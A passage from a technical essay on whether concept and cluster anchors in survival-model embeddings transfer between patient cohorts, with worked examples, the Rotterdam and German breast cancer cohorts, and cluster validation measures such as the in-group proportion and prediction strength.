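For example, if the first cohort has two equal clusters at (1, 0) and (-1, 0), the anchor for the cluster at (1, 0) is (1, 0). If a new group at (0, 1) makes up 30% of the second cohort, that anchor becomes (1, -0.3), which turns it by 17 degrees. The two-cluster guarantee no longer holds because there are now three groups.

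### Offsets and re-centring

A projection also depends on the origin. Suppose a hospital reuses the anchor (1, 0) with its published centre of mass at (0, 0), but the hospital's equipment adds the same offset to every patient's embedding. Without the offset, two of the patients would have embeddings (1, 0) and (-1, 0).

| Offset | Embeddings | Projections with the published centre | Projections with the hospital's own centre |
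|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0) and (-1, 0) | 1 and -1 | 1 and -1 |
| (2, 0) | (3, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 and -1 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 2) and (-1, 2) | 0.45 and -0.45 | 1 and -1 |

An offset along the anchor makes two opposite patients look identical. An offset perpendicular to the anchor preserves their order but shrinks both patients' values towards zero, so a reader might conclude that the anchor hardly matters in this hospital.

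Re-centring subtracts the target cohort's own mean embedding instead of the published one, which removes any offset that is the same for every patient. Real offsets are rarely that uniform. If a laboratory reports every creatinine value 10% too high, a nonlinear encoder will move some patients' embeddings further than others. An encoder like Chen's, which gives every embedding a length of 1, cannot shift all embeddings by the same vector, and a large shift would instead crowd them together on one side of the sphere. If the size of the error is known, it is therefore better to correct the raw values before encoding them.

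Re-centring also erases real differences. Suppose the offset of (2, 0) arose because the hospital's patients are all more seriously ill, and the anchor points towards serious illness. The published centre then correctly places both patients far on the ill side of the source cohort's average. After re-centring, one of them has a projection of -1, which is correct relative to the hospital's other patients but misleading if read on the source cohort's scale. The embeddings are the same whether the equipment or the patients caused the offset, so only outside evidence could identify the cause, such as results from both laboratories on the same blood samples.

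When the proportions have changed, re-centring can do harm even if every measurement is accurate. Take the source cohort A from the three-cluster example, with its anchor for cluster 1, and apply that anchor to patients from B:

| Patient at the mean of | Projection with A's centre | Projection with B's centre |
|---|---|---|
| cluster 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| cluster 2 | -0.83 | -0.15 |
| cluster 3 | -0.34 | -0.65 |

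These patients have the same embeddings in both cohorts, so no correction was needed, but re-centring reversed the order of clusters 2 and 3. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a similar problem in prediction, where methods that work well after a change in how images are acquired fail after a change in prevalence. It proposes a way to classify a shift as prevalence, covariate or both. With that classification, an analyst could avoid re-centring when only prevalence has shifted. The covariate label would be less helpful if it covers both new scanners and different patients, since re-centring is suitable only for a change of scanner.

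### Concept anchors that absorb other traits

A concept anchor compares the patients who have a trait with an average, so it includes every other way in which they differ. Suppose the examples for "female" are all the women in the anchor data. If π is the share of women, and m_F and m_M are the mean embeddings of women and men, then

$$\mu_{\text{female}} = (1-\pi)(m_F - m_M)$$

This is the two-group case, so the share of women does not affect the anchor's direction, but the age difference between women and men does. Suppose that being female adds (0, 1) to an embedding and each decade of age adds (0.5, 0). In a cohort where the women are ten years older than the men on average, the anchor points along (0.5, 1). In a cohort where they are ten years younger, it points along (-0.5, 1). The two anchors are 53 degrees apart, although the encoder encodes sex and age the same way in both cohorts.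 If the encoder ignored sex, the "female" anchors would represent only age and would point in opposite directions, along (0.5, 0) and (-0.5, 0).

Modest correlations are enough to cause this. If the correlation between being female and age is r, and ages have a standard deviation of σ, the age gap between women and men is

$$\frac{r\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

With equal numbers of women and men, a standard deviation of 12 years and a correlation of 0.3, the age gap is about 7 years. In the example above, that would tilt the anchor by 20 degrees. Classifiers may tolerate a higher correlation, because they can learn to discount the correlated trait. In the *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) experiments, linear classifiers recovered concepts equally well until the correlation between two concepts reached about 0.5, and then got worse. A difference of means has no such threshold, because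 the age gap grows in proportion to the correlation.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found this pattern in photographs of celebrities. Beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, and their concept vectors were similar. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call such vectors entangled, and point out that a researcher who measures a model's sensitivity to one concept then also measures its sensitivity to the other without knowing it.

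The clearest evidence that the data alone can cause this comes from *ICON decomposition* (2026). Rane, Simnacher and colleagues trained a network to classify skin lesions on images without a certain artefact, the visible edge of a microscope lens. They then kept the network fixed and changed only the dataset used to examine it, adding the artefact to images of melanoma so that the correlation between the two rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The network could not have learned to rely on an artefact it had never seen, but the importance that a linear classifier assigned to the artefact rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts. The scores from two kinds of concept vector, one of them covariance-based like the difference of means, stayed high and drifted up and down. These scores measure importance, so they do not show how far the vectors turned.

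Rane and colleagues' own method splits the variation in a layer's output among all the concepts at once, assigning any variation that several concepts share to whichever contributes most. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the artefact. In simulations, it was more accurate than seven other methods in the network's internal layers, though far from exact. The method reports only shares of variation, so it can show that an anchor is confounded but does not supply a better one.

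To compare women and men of the same age, an analyst could regress each coordinate of the embeddings on sex and age together. The coefficients for sex then form a vector, which in the example is (0, 1) in both cohorts. This only works for traits that the hospital has recorded, and only if the cohort includes women and men across the same range of ages. Some traits are hard to separate from age. For example, few women of 35 have been through the menopause, so hardly any cohort could provide a "postmenopausal" anchor that is free of age.

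Erogullari and colleagues instead adjusted their concept vectors until they were nearly at right angles, and the vectors still separated the labelled images almost as well as before. Erogullari and colleagues assume the embedding has many more dimensions than concepts. Chen allowed at most ten dimensions for the SUPPORT model, which has fourteen features, so the directions for those features cannot all be at right angles. Forcing two vectors apart would also be wrong if the encoder represents the two traits similarly.

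Chen's method allows a further complication, because the examples may come from outside the anchor data. If the supplied women have the mean embedding m'_F, the anchor is

$$\mu_{\text{female}} = (1-\pi)(m_F - m_M) + (m'_F - m_F)$$

The second term is the difference between the women in the two sources. If the examples came from a geriatric ward and the centre of mass from a general hospital, the anchor would point partly towards old age even if women and men were equally old within each institution.

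### Sampling error

Two samples from the same population also give slightly different anchors, so an angle between two cohorts need not mean that their populations differ. To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that patients vary around their cluster's mean with a standard deviation of s in each of the d coordinates. Let n be the number of anchor patients and n_j the number in cluster j. The centre of mass includes the cluster's own patients, so the errors in the two means partly cancel, and the variance of the anchor in each coordinate is

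$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{n_j}-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Errors along the anchor only change its length. The other d - 1 coordinates turn it, by an angle in radians of about

$$\theta \approx \frac{s\,\sqrt{d-1}\,\sqrt{1/n_j-1/n}}{\|\mu_j\|}$$

A quarter of Chen's German breast cancer dataset is about 171 patients, or 57 in each of three equal clusters. With illustrative values of s = 0.3, d = 8 (Chen considered five to ten dimensions) and an anchor length of 0.7, the angle between the estimated anchor and the true one would be about 7 degrees. Two independent estimates would differ by about 7 × √2, or 10 degrees. The 34-degree angle in the three-cluster example is therefore well beyond what chance would produce in cohorts of this size.

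Anchor directions are much less reliable when the cluster is small or the anchor is short. With ten patients in the cluster instead of 57, the error rises to about 20 degrees. With an anchor length of 0.2 instead of 0.7, meaning the cluster barely differs from the average, the error is about 25 degrees. A hospital can use the same formula to help set a threshold before it reuses an anchor.

The formula assumes the clusters and their proportions are known. In practice the algorithm has to find the clusters, and on another sample it may draw the boundaries elsewhere or merge two groups. The true error is therefore larger than the formula gives, possibly much larger if the clusters overlap.

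Research on concept vectors supports the view that estimated directions vary less with larger samples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the concept examples fixed and drew different sets of between 10 and 300 random examples. The variance of the vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. This held for images, text and tables, including a "female" concept in a network that predicts income. Schnoor and colleagues also treat the concept examples as random, and give the same rate when both sets of examples grow.

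The difference matters because concept examples are usually scarce. Wenkmann and Garreau mention an average of 50 per concept in one widely used image collection. When a concept anchor's examples come from a separate sample, the expression in brackets becomes 1/n_C + 1/n, where n_C is the number of examples. With 50 examples and the other values as above, the error would stay near 9 degrees no matter how many anchor patients the hospital added.

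More data cannot remove a difference between populations. With ten times as many patients in each cohort, the sampling error for the cluster anchor would fall from 7 degrees to about 2, but the two anchors for cluster 1 would stay about 34 degrees apart, and that angle would be estimated more precisely. Measured agreement between real datasets reflects both chance and real differences.

### Reweighting the source cohort

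If two cohorts differ only in their group proportions, an analyst can calculate the target cohort's anchors from source patients. Each source patient in group k gets the weight q_k/p_k, where q_k is the group's share of the target cohort and p_k its share of the source cohort. The weighted centre of mass and the anchors then match the target's.

To reweight cohort A to match B, patients in clusters 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 1, 1/7 and 7. The anchor for cluster 1 changes from (0.9, -0.7) to (1.5, -0.1), as it should. But if A has 171 patients, only about 17 of them belong to cluster 3, and these now carry 70% of the total weight. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

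$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_k q_k^2/p_k}$$

Here it gives 33, so the weighted centre of mass is about as uncertain as one from 33 unweighted patients.

A hospital that can embed many of its own patients can estimate its anchors directly. Reweighting is more useful when the hospital has too few patients to estimate the cluster means but enough to estimate the proportions. It can also help explain why two sets of anchors differ. If the reweighted source anchor matches the target's own anchor, the different proportions are enough to explain the difference. If a large angle remains between them, something else has changed, such as the patients within the groups or the measurements.

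An analyst can also compute weights without clusters, by training a classifier to predict each patient's cohort from their features and using its predicted odds to give more weight to source patients who resemble the target cohort. Because the encoder computes embeddings from the features alone, perfect weights would reproduce the target's full distribution of embeddings, including shifts within groups. But weights tend to become more extreme as they balance more features, which reduces the effective sample size.

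Neither version can correct a measurement error. If the target laboratory reports creatinine too high, the classifier will give more weight to source patients whose kidneys are worse, and the reweighted anchor will describe a sicker population than the hospital has. Reweighting also cannot represent a group that the source cohort lacks, because there are no patients to weight.

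## The breast cancer case: trained in Rotterdam, visualised on a German trial

In Chen's breast cancer example, the model was trained on a Rotterdam cohort and the anchors and plots come from a German trial, so there is a real change of population. Statisticians have often used these two cohorts to study whether survival models transfer, so there is independent evidence of how much the cohorts differ and how well Dutch models predict German outcomes.

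### Two cohorts with affected lymph nodes

The Rotterdam tumour bank holds records of 2,982 patients with primary breast cancer, who had surgery between 1978 and 1993 according to *The super learner for time-to-event outcomes* (2025). In 1,546 of them, the cancer had reached the lymph nodes, which worsens the outlook. The German Breast Cancer Study Group (GBSG) recruited only such node-positive patients, enrolling 720 between July 1984 and December 1989. Its trial compared three cycles of chemotherapy with six and tested hormone treatment with tamoxifen. Complete records exist for 686 patients, of whom 299 had a recurrence or died. Median follow-up was nearly five years, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024), compared with almost nine in Rotterdam.

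Royston and Altman left out the node-negative Rotterdam patients to match the trial. The figures below come from their comparison, except for the chemotherapy row.

| | Rotterdam, node-positive | GBSG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,546 | 686 |
| Mean age (standard deviation) | 56.0 (13.0) | 53.1 (10.1) |
| Past the menopause | 59% | 58% |
| Mean number of positive nodes | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Tumour up to 20 mm | 32% | 26% |
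| Tumour 20 to 50 mm | 51% | 66% |
| Tumour over 50 mm | 17% | 8% |
| Hormone treatment | 22% | 36% |
| Chemotherapy | at most 58% | 100% |
| Mean oestrogen receptor level (fmol/l) | 165 | 96 |
| Mean progesterone receptor level (fmol/l) | 156 | 110 |

The cohorts are similar in age, menopausal status and number of affected nodes. Very large tumours were half as common in the trial, and its patients received more treatment. Average levels of hormone receptors, the proteins through which hormones can stimulate a tumour, were clearly lower in the trial. Royston and Altman suggest that the laboratories may have measured receptors differently, in which case the same tumour would have had different recorded levels in the two cohorts.

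*Calibrated Transfer Learning for Survival Prediction and Treatment Inference* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 552 node-positive Rotterdam patients had chemotherapy but no hormone treatment. Since 1,207 patients had no hormone treatment, 655 had neither treatment. The 58% limit for chemotherapy follows from this count.

The 552 patients differ from the trial's patients by about one standard deviation in age and menopausal status, although the full Rotterdam cohort has similar averages to the trial for both. Rotterdam doctors seem to have given chemotherapy mainly to younger women, whereas everyone in the trial received it. Chemotherapy is not among the seven features in Chen's model. If it helped, a network trained on the Rotterdam data would have learned part of the benefit as an effect of youth, and its predictions for older German women could be too pessimistic.

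### Recurrence or death

Royston and Altman cut off follow-up in the Rotterdam cohort at 84 months, the longest available in the German trial. Of the 1,080 events, 965, or nearly 90%, fell within that period. These events include recurrences as well as deaths, and 965 is 62% of the 1,546 patients. Katzman and colleagues, who used the same two cohorts for DeepSurv, write that nearly 90% of the Rotterdam patients have an observed death time. They appear to have taken that figure from Royston and Altman's share of events.

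Other descriptions of the data support this reading. *Survival stacking* (2021) reports that 38% of the 1,546 patients are censored, which leaves 62% with an event. According to *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (2025), 106 patients died without a relapse and 771 died after one. Those 877 deaths are 57% of the cohort, even over the full follow-up. The mistake also appears in *DeepHazard* (2020), which describes the outcome as time to death and puts the share with an event at 90%.

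Chen also describes both breast cancer datasets as data on time until death, but the trial's public records contain only recurrence-free survival, the time from surgery to recurrence or death, whichever comes first. Chen's concordance index is nearly identical to that of Katzman and colleagues, so Chen probably used the same 1,546 patients and the same outcome. If so, the survival heatmaps show the predicted chance of being alive without a recurrence. Readers who take this for the chance of being alive would underestimate the patients' survival, since about a fifth of the Rotterdam patients who relapsed had not died by the end of follow-up.

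Descriptions of the data also differ on one of the seven features. *Survival stacking* lists tumour grade, a measure of how abnormal the cells look, where Chen lists tumour size. Royston and Altman excluded grade because the two cohorts had graded tumours under different protocols. If the column contains grade, one of the encoder's inputs changed meaning between the cohorts.

### Three anchors from German patients

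Chen built the network the same way as for SUPPORT, including the step that fixes the length of every embedding. The network's concordance index on GBSG was 0.677. Chen then took a random quarter of the German patients, about 171, as anchor data and used the features of the other 515 for the plots. The log-rank p-values suggested three clusters.

The anchor for cluster 1 points towards older women, mostly past the menopause, with few affected nodes. The anchor for cluster 3 points towards younger women, also with few affected nodes. The model predicts long survival in both groups. The anchor for cluster 2 points towards women with many affected nodes and often large tumours, whose predicted survival is short. These are the p-values for all seven features:

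| Feature | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| age | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| postmenopausal | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.063 | 5.6 × 10⁻³³ |
| number of positive nodes | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| oestrogen receptor | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0021 |
| progesterone receptor | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.26 |
| tumour size | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.26 |
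| hormone treatment | 0.0084 | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The p-values make weak associations look strong. With seven projection bins and four levels per feature, the result for age in cluster 2 corresponds to a Cramér's V of about 0.19, while an unrelated feature would typically give 0.11 in a cohort of this size. The result for nodes in the same cluster corresponds to about 0.58, a strong association.

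Hormone treatment ranks second for cluster 2, ahead of tumour size. It describes what doctors did, whereas age and tumour size describe the patient and the tumour. The encoder receives it as an input, and in Royston and Altman's model of the Rotterdam data, treated women had a hazard about 30% lower than otherwise similar untreated women. The anchor for cluster 2 may therefore point partly towards women who did not get tamoxifen. Wang and colleagues note that the German trial also included patients treated according to preference rather than at random, and that the public data do not identify them.

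### What came from Rotterdam

The model was trained on Rotterdam patients, but the centre of mass, the clusters and the anchors all came from German patients, so the example does not show that anchors estimated in Rotterdam would hold in Germany. Chen gives no Rotterdam anchors to compare with the German ones. The feature tests are valid because the two cohorts are independent, but they would be just as valid if the Rotterdam anchors were completely different from the German ones.

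The feature associations are also weak evidence that the encoder learned something in Rotterdam that applies in Germany. Even a network with random weights would tend to place women of similar age and node count near one another, so clusters of its embeddings would also differ in both features. Showing that training mattered would require comparing the trained encoder with an untrained one, or using the German patients' outcomes.

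Chen uses the German outcomes for two results, the concordance index and the log-rank tests between clusters. The log-rank tests were based on few events. If the 171 anchor patients had events at the same rate as the whole trial, they had about 75 events, or roughly 25 per cluster.

The survival heatmaps show only predictions, which combine the network's risk scores with the baseline hazard from Rotterdam. The short survival along the anchor for cluster 2 is therefore what the model predicts for women like these from the Rotterdam data. Chen does not plot the survival observed in the trial.

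### Predicted and observed outcomes in the trial

Royston and Altman did compare predictions with German outcomes, using a simpler model. Their Cox model, fitted to the Rotterdam patients, uses six features: age, menopausal status, tumour size, number of nodes, oestrogen receptor level and hormone treatment. Age and number of nodes enter the model through curved functions. They call the model's risk score the prognostic index.

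They then calculated the index for the German patients with the Rotterdam weights and fitted a new Cox model with the index as its only variable. The coefficient, called the calibration slope, is 1 if a given difference in the index corresponds to the same hazard ratio in Germany as in Rotterdam. A slope below 1 means that the Dutch model exaggerates the differences between patients. The slope was 0.97 with a standard error of 0.11, so the data are compatible with slopes from about 0.75 to 1.19. A joint test for changes in the individual weights gave a p-value of 0.6. The test therefore gives no sign that the weight for age was wrong in the trial, as it might have been because of the difference in chemotherapy, but it could miss a modest change in one weight.

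Royston and Altman report a concordance index of 0.673 in Rotterdam and 0.658 in the trial (standard error 0.016). Katzman and colleagues obtained 0.676 on the same German patients with DeepSurv and 0.659 with a linear Cox model. Their interval for DeepSurv, 0.673 to 0.679, looks far too narrow for 686 patients given Royston and Altman's standard error. The network may well rank patients slightly better, but these figures do not establish it.

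To check the predicted probabilities as well as the ranking, Royston and Altman divided the patients into four risk groups and compared the predicted share without recurrence or death with the share observed in the trial:

| Risk group | German patients | Predicted, 2 years | Observed, 2 years | Predicted, 5 years | Observed, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 124 | 88% | 88% | 73% | 68% |
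| Fairly good | 277 | 78% | 85% | 54% | 59% |
| Fairly poor | 225 | 63% | 61% | 32% | 37% |
| Poor | 60 | 47% | 53% | 16% | 11% |

Most of the gaps are within about one standard error, but the gap for the "fairly good" group at two years is about three standard errors. The model predicted that about 61 of these 277 women would have had a recurrence or died by then, while the observed rate corresponds to about 42. Averaged over all 686 patients, the predictions were too pessimistic by two or three percentage points at both times.

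Royston and Altman suggest that the early error may arise because the hazards are not proportional, and a test in the German data gave some evidence of this (p = 0.03). Selection could also contribute, since trials tend to exclude patients who are expected to die soon. DeepSurv also assumes proportional hazards and takes its baseline hazard from Rotterdam, so Chen's survival heatmaps may well have errors of a similar size. Such errors would not change the contrast between the cluster 2 anchor and the other two, but they matter to anyone reading a survival probability off the heatmap.

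### Why good predictions do not validate the anchors

It would be natural to conclude that if the Dutch risk score works in Germany, the embeddings behind it must work too. But the score depends on only one direction in the space of embeddings. DeepSurv's last layer computes it as a weighted sum:

$$f(x) = w^\top \phi(x) + b$$

If a change in measurement shifts every German embedding by a vector δ, each score changes by w·δ. A shift perpendicular to w therefore leaves the scores, the concordance index and the calibration slope unchanged, but it can still change the projections. In the earlier example with two patients, a shift perpendicular to the anchor shrank their projections from 1 and -1 to 0.45 and -0.45. If w points in the anchor's direction, the same shift leaves both risk scores unchanged.

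The oestrogen receptor is a plausible source of such a shift. In Royston and Altman's model, its weight is -0.34 per 1,000 fmol/l, so the gap of 69 fmol/l between the cohorts changes the hazard by only about 2%. A difference between laboratories would therefore hardly affect their validation. But the receptor is clearly associated with the projection on the anchor for cluster 1, so the same difference might affect the anchors more than the predictions.

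Clusters 1 and 3 raise a similar problem. Both have few affected nodes and long predicted survival, and they differ mainly in age. This difference is therefore largely unrelated to risk, so a model could predict German outcomes well even if the distinction between the clusters had not carried over from Rotterdam.

Chen's design would also hide a uniform shift, because Chen measured the projections from the German patients' own centre of mass.

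### How demanding the case is

This change of population is mild compared with what a hospital might face when it adopts a foreign model. Both cohorts consist of node-positive breast cancer patients from neighbouring countries, with overlapping dates of treatment and the same definition of the outcome. Royston and Altman chose them as comparable datasets. On their prognostic index, the average German patient was only 0.18 standard deviations below the average Rotterdam patient. The risk group whose share differed most was the "poor" group, which made up 9% of the trial and 16% of the Rotterdam cohort.

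There are some signs that added features improved the Rotterdam models' predictions less in the German trial than in Rotterdam. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*, fitted two Cox models to Rotterdam patients, one with the number of nodes and the oestrogen receptor level and one without them. They measured the mean squared error of the predicted chance of five-year recurrence-free survival. In the German trial, the two features reduced this error by 0.009 to 0.011, depending on how the Rotterdam data were split, and every confidence interval included zero. When the models were trained on earlier Rotterdam patients and tested on later ones, the reduction was about 0.02 and no interval included zero.

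Both test sets had 686 patients, so their size does not explain the difference. Chance could explain it, because the intervals from the two tests overlap. The difference might also mean that the number of nodes, the feature most strongly associated with the anchor for cluster 2, was less informative in Germany than in Rotterdam, but Royston and Altman found no sign that the weights had changed.

Wang and colleagues tested a harder transfer by training a neural Cox model on only the 552 Rotterdam patients who had chemotherapy but no hormone treatment. These patients were much younger than those in the German trial. They kept the model's risk score fixed and re-estimated the baseline hazard in Germany. The score ranked German patients almost as well as a Cox model trained on German patients, with a concordance index of 0.686 compared with 0.690.

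However, a weighted sum of the clinical features accounted for more than 99.5% of the variation in their network's score among German patients. Only a handful of weights had to be roughly right in both countries for the prediction to transfer. Chen's network has a different design and may have learned more complicated patterns, but its concordance index on the German patients is no higher. Because these cohorts have only seven features, with a nearly linear relation to risk, an encoder is unlikely to fail on them in the ways that would matter for a network trained on images or thousands of laboratory values.

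## Whether the groups behind the anchors exist in the second cohort

Chen's three German anchors come from three clusters in the embeddings of about 171 women. Such an anchor is easiest to interpret if its cluster is a real group that another hospital would also find, such as a subtype of the disease. But many clustering algorithms return as many clusters as the analyst requests, whether or not the patients fall into groups, so the analyst has to check separately that the group exists in both the source and target cohorts.

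### Three clusters or five in the same embeddings

Chen got either five or three clusters from the same SUPPORT embeddings, depending on the clustering algorithm, so a different number of clusters in a second hospital would not prove that its patients differ. Chen also varied the number of clusters with the algorithm that had given five. With fewer than five, each cluster looked like a combination of the original five. With more than five, some clusters had such similar features and survival curves that Chen thought they should probably be merged. Even among the five, clusters 1 and 5 are both associated with elderly patients who often have cancer and other illnesses. We would expect this pattern if seriously ill patients vary gradually, but five overlapping groups could also produce it.

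Hennig (2015) explains in *Clustering strategy and method selection* that different clustering methods suit different aims. An analyst who wants compact groups may need a different algorithm from one who wants groups separated by empty space, and both choices can be right. To compare two cohorts, the analyst should therefore use the same algorithm, number of clusters and preprocessing in both.

### Why every patient gets a cluster

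The simplest way to apply source clusters to new patients is to assign each patient to the cluster with the nearest mean. One mean is always nearest, so every patient ends up in a cluster.

Suppose the embeddings lie on a line from mild to severe illness, and the source clusters have means of 1 and 6, so the boundary between them is 3.5. A second hospital has a single group of patients, normally distributed around 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The rule assigns 31% of them to the severe cluster, although the hospital has no such group. These patients average 4.1, which is closer to their own hospital's mean of 3 than to the severe cluster's mean of 6.

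Mixture models give each patient a probability for each cluster, but this doesn't solve the problem because the probabilities must add up to 1. If both clusters have the same spread, a patient at 12 gets a probability of nearly 1 for the severe cluster because the mild one is even further away.

### Clusters cut from a continuum

K-means, a common clustering algorithm, looks for the k means that minimise the total squared distance from patients to their nearest mean. *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength* (Tibshirani and Walther, 2005) describes the result as dividing the space into k polygonal regions. If the patients form a continuum, the boundaries depend on where most of them are.

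Suppose two hospitals treat patients with severity scores from 0 to 10. In hospital A, the number of patients falls linearly as severity increases, and in hospital B it rises linearly. With two clusters and many patients, k-means puts the boundary at 3.8 in A and 6.2 in B, so a patient with a score of 5 is in the severe cluster in A and the mild cluster in B. If hospital B used A's clusters, 24% of its patients would get a different label than they get from B's own clusters.

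When the data lie on a line, the anchor for the severe cluster still points the same way in both hospitals. With more dimensions, whether the anchors agree depends on the shape of the data cloud. If the cloud is round, k-means with two clusters can cut it equally well in any direction, so the anchor's direction is random, and two samples can give anchors at right angles. If the cloud is long and thin, k-means cuts across it, and both samples give an anchor along its length. Anchors from two cohorts can therefore agree closely even when there are no distinct groups. Such an anchor can still be useful as an axis, but a high projection means that a patient is towards one end of the cloud, not that the patient belongs to a group.

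The breast cancer clusters could be a mixture of the two cases. Age is continuous, but the encoder receives menopausal status as a yes or no, which might create a real gap between older and younger women. If so, the gap should appear in any cohort with both pre- and postmenopausal women, though Chen did not test this.

### The in-group proportion

In *Are clusters found in one dataset present in another dataset?* (2007), Kapp and Tibshirani introduced a measure for individual clusters, the in-group proportion. The analyst assigns each target patient to the nearest source cluster, then finds the target patient most similar to each one. For cluster u, the in-group proportion is

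$$\mathrm{IGP}(u) = \frac{\text{patients in } u \text{ whose nearest neighbour is also in } u}{\text{patients in } u}$$

A cluster boundary separates few points from their nearest neighbours if it runs through empty space, but many if it runs through a dense region.

Take the source clusters with means of 1 and 6 again, and two target cohorts of eight patients:

- Cohort G has two groups: 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 5.8, 6.3, 6.7, 7.0.
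- Cohort C has patients all along the line: 0, 1, 2.1, 3, 4.2, 5.1, 6.3, 7.2.

The boundary at 3.5 puts four patients on each side in both cohorts. Every patient's nearest neighbour is on the same side, so both clusters have an in-group proportion of 1 in each cohort. A proportion of 1 is therefore not enough to show that there are groups.

To interpret the value, the analyst needs its null distribution, the values that arbitrary clusters would produce. One way to generate it is to repeatedly replace the source means with random ones, reassign the same patients, and recalculate the proportion. The p-value is the share of random clusterings whose proportion is at least as high as that of the real one.

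With eight patients on a line there are only seven possible boundaries, so we can list them all. For example, a boundary after the third patient in cohort G leaves 0, 0.5 and 0.9 on the left. The nearest neighbour of 0.9 is 1.2, on the other side, so the left cluster's proportion is 2/3. On the right, only 1.2 has its nearest neighbour across the boundary, so the proportion is 4/5. Kapp and Tibshirani test each cluster separately, but for this small example the table gives the lower of the two proportions:

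| Patients left of the boundary | Cohort G (two groups) | Cohort C (continuum) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **4 (source clusters)** | **1** | **1** |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

If all seven boundaries are equally likely, the p-value is 1/7, or 0.14, in cohort G and 3/7, or 0.43, in cohort C. Eight patients are too few for a p-value below 0.14, but G is the only cohort where the source clusters do better than every other division.

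Shuffling the labels among the patients would give a worse null distribution, because even an arbitrary cut through a continuum would score better than shuffled labels. Neighbouring patients usually fall on the same side of any cut.

The in-group proportion also does not show whether the target group is the same as the source group. If the right-hand patients in G were all near 12 instead of 6, they would still be assigned to the severe cluster, and its in-group proportion would still be 1. The analyst should therefore also compare the group's mean with the source cluster's mean.

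### Prediction strength

Prediction strength compares the source clusters with clusters found in the target data. Tibshirani and Walther designed it to choose the number of clusters within one population, using one sample for training and another for testing. With a source and a target cohort in these roles, the steps are:

1. Cluster the target patients into k clusters.
2. Cluster the source patients into k clusters with the same algorithm.
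3. Assign the target patients to the source clusters.
4. For each target cluster, calculate the share of its pairs of patients that the source clusters also put together.
5. Take the lowest share.

If A_j is the set of patients in target cluster j and n_j is their number, then

$$\mathrm{ps}(k) = \min_{j}\ \frac{1}{n_j(n_j-1)} \sum_{i \neq i' \in A_j} \mathbb{1}\{\text{the source clusters put } i \text{ and } i' \text{ together}\}$$

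Prediction strength counts pairs of patients, so the analyst doesn't have to match source clusters to target clusters. It is also strict. If a target cluster has ten patients and the source clusters divide them eight to two, 29 of the 45 pairs stay together, for a value of 0.64. Tibshirani and Walther recommend choosing the largest number of clusters that keeps prediction strength above 0.8 or 0.9. If the source clusters split a large target cluster in two, about 89% of its patients must stay together for the value to reach 0.8.

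They tried the measure on gene activity in 85 breast cancer patients. Earlier researchers had found at least four classes among the patients' tumours. With hierarchical clustering, which builds clusters by merging individual patients, the prediction strength was 0.53 for two clusters, 0.42 for three and 0.34 for four. They warn that this algorithm may form quite different large groups in each half of the data. But even with k-means, which is better at finding large groups, the division into the two main branches reached only 0.59.

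Those low values came from splitting a single dataset, so a difference between populations cannot explain them. The same kind of split can serve as a baseline for comparing cohorts. If two halves of the source cohort disagree, the clusters were never stable enough to carry over. If the halves agree but the target cohort does not, the cause is more likely a difference in the patients, the measurements or the cohort sizes.

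A high prediction strength does not prove that groups exist either. In the severity example, neither hospital has groups, yet two large samples from hospital A would both give a boundary near 3.8, and so a prediction strength close to 1. Between A and B it would be about 0.53, because A's boundary splits B's mild cluster. That drop reflects only a change in density.

### Clustering again or transferring the clusters

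*Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data* (Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix, 2021) brings these approaches into one framework and distinguishes two ways of using a second dataset. In method-based validation, the analyst runs the same clustering method again on the new patients. In result-based validation, the analyst keeps the original clusters and assigns the new patients to them.

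Either way, the analyst can compare the old and new clusters by their internal properties, such as means and relative sizes, by their associations with outside variables such as survival, and by their appearance in plots. After clustering again, the analyst may first have to match the new clusters to the old ones, for instance by minimising the total distance between matched means. A stability check, such as prediction strength, gives every new patient two labels, one from each approach, and measures how well they agree.

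The rule for assigning new patients should resemble the original algorithm as closely as possible. Assigning each patient to the cluster with the nearest mean suits k-means, and the fitted mixture model would be the natural choice for Chen's clusters. Ullmann and colleagues also stress that researchers should not use the second dataset to choose the method, and that even a clustering chosen for its stability in the first dataset may fail in the second.

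*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) illustrates the stability check with random splits of a dataset. A classifier learned the cluster labels in 70% of the data and predicted labels for the rest, which was also clustered separately. In one dataset with four clusters, the predicted labels overlapped strongly with those from the separate clustering. In a cancer dataset they agreed less well, and two of the clusters were confused with each other.

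A difference in survival is weak evidence that a group from the first cohort also exists in the second. If hospital B assigned its patients to hospital A's clusters, those in the severe cluster would surely die sooner than those in the mild one, but splitting patients at any point on a severity scale would produce the same result.

### Four types of sepsis

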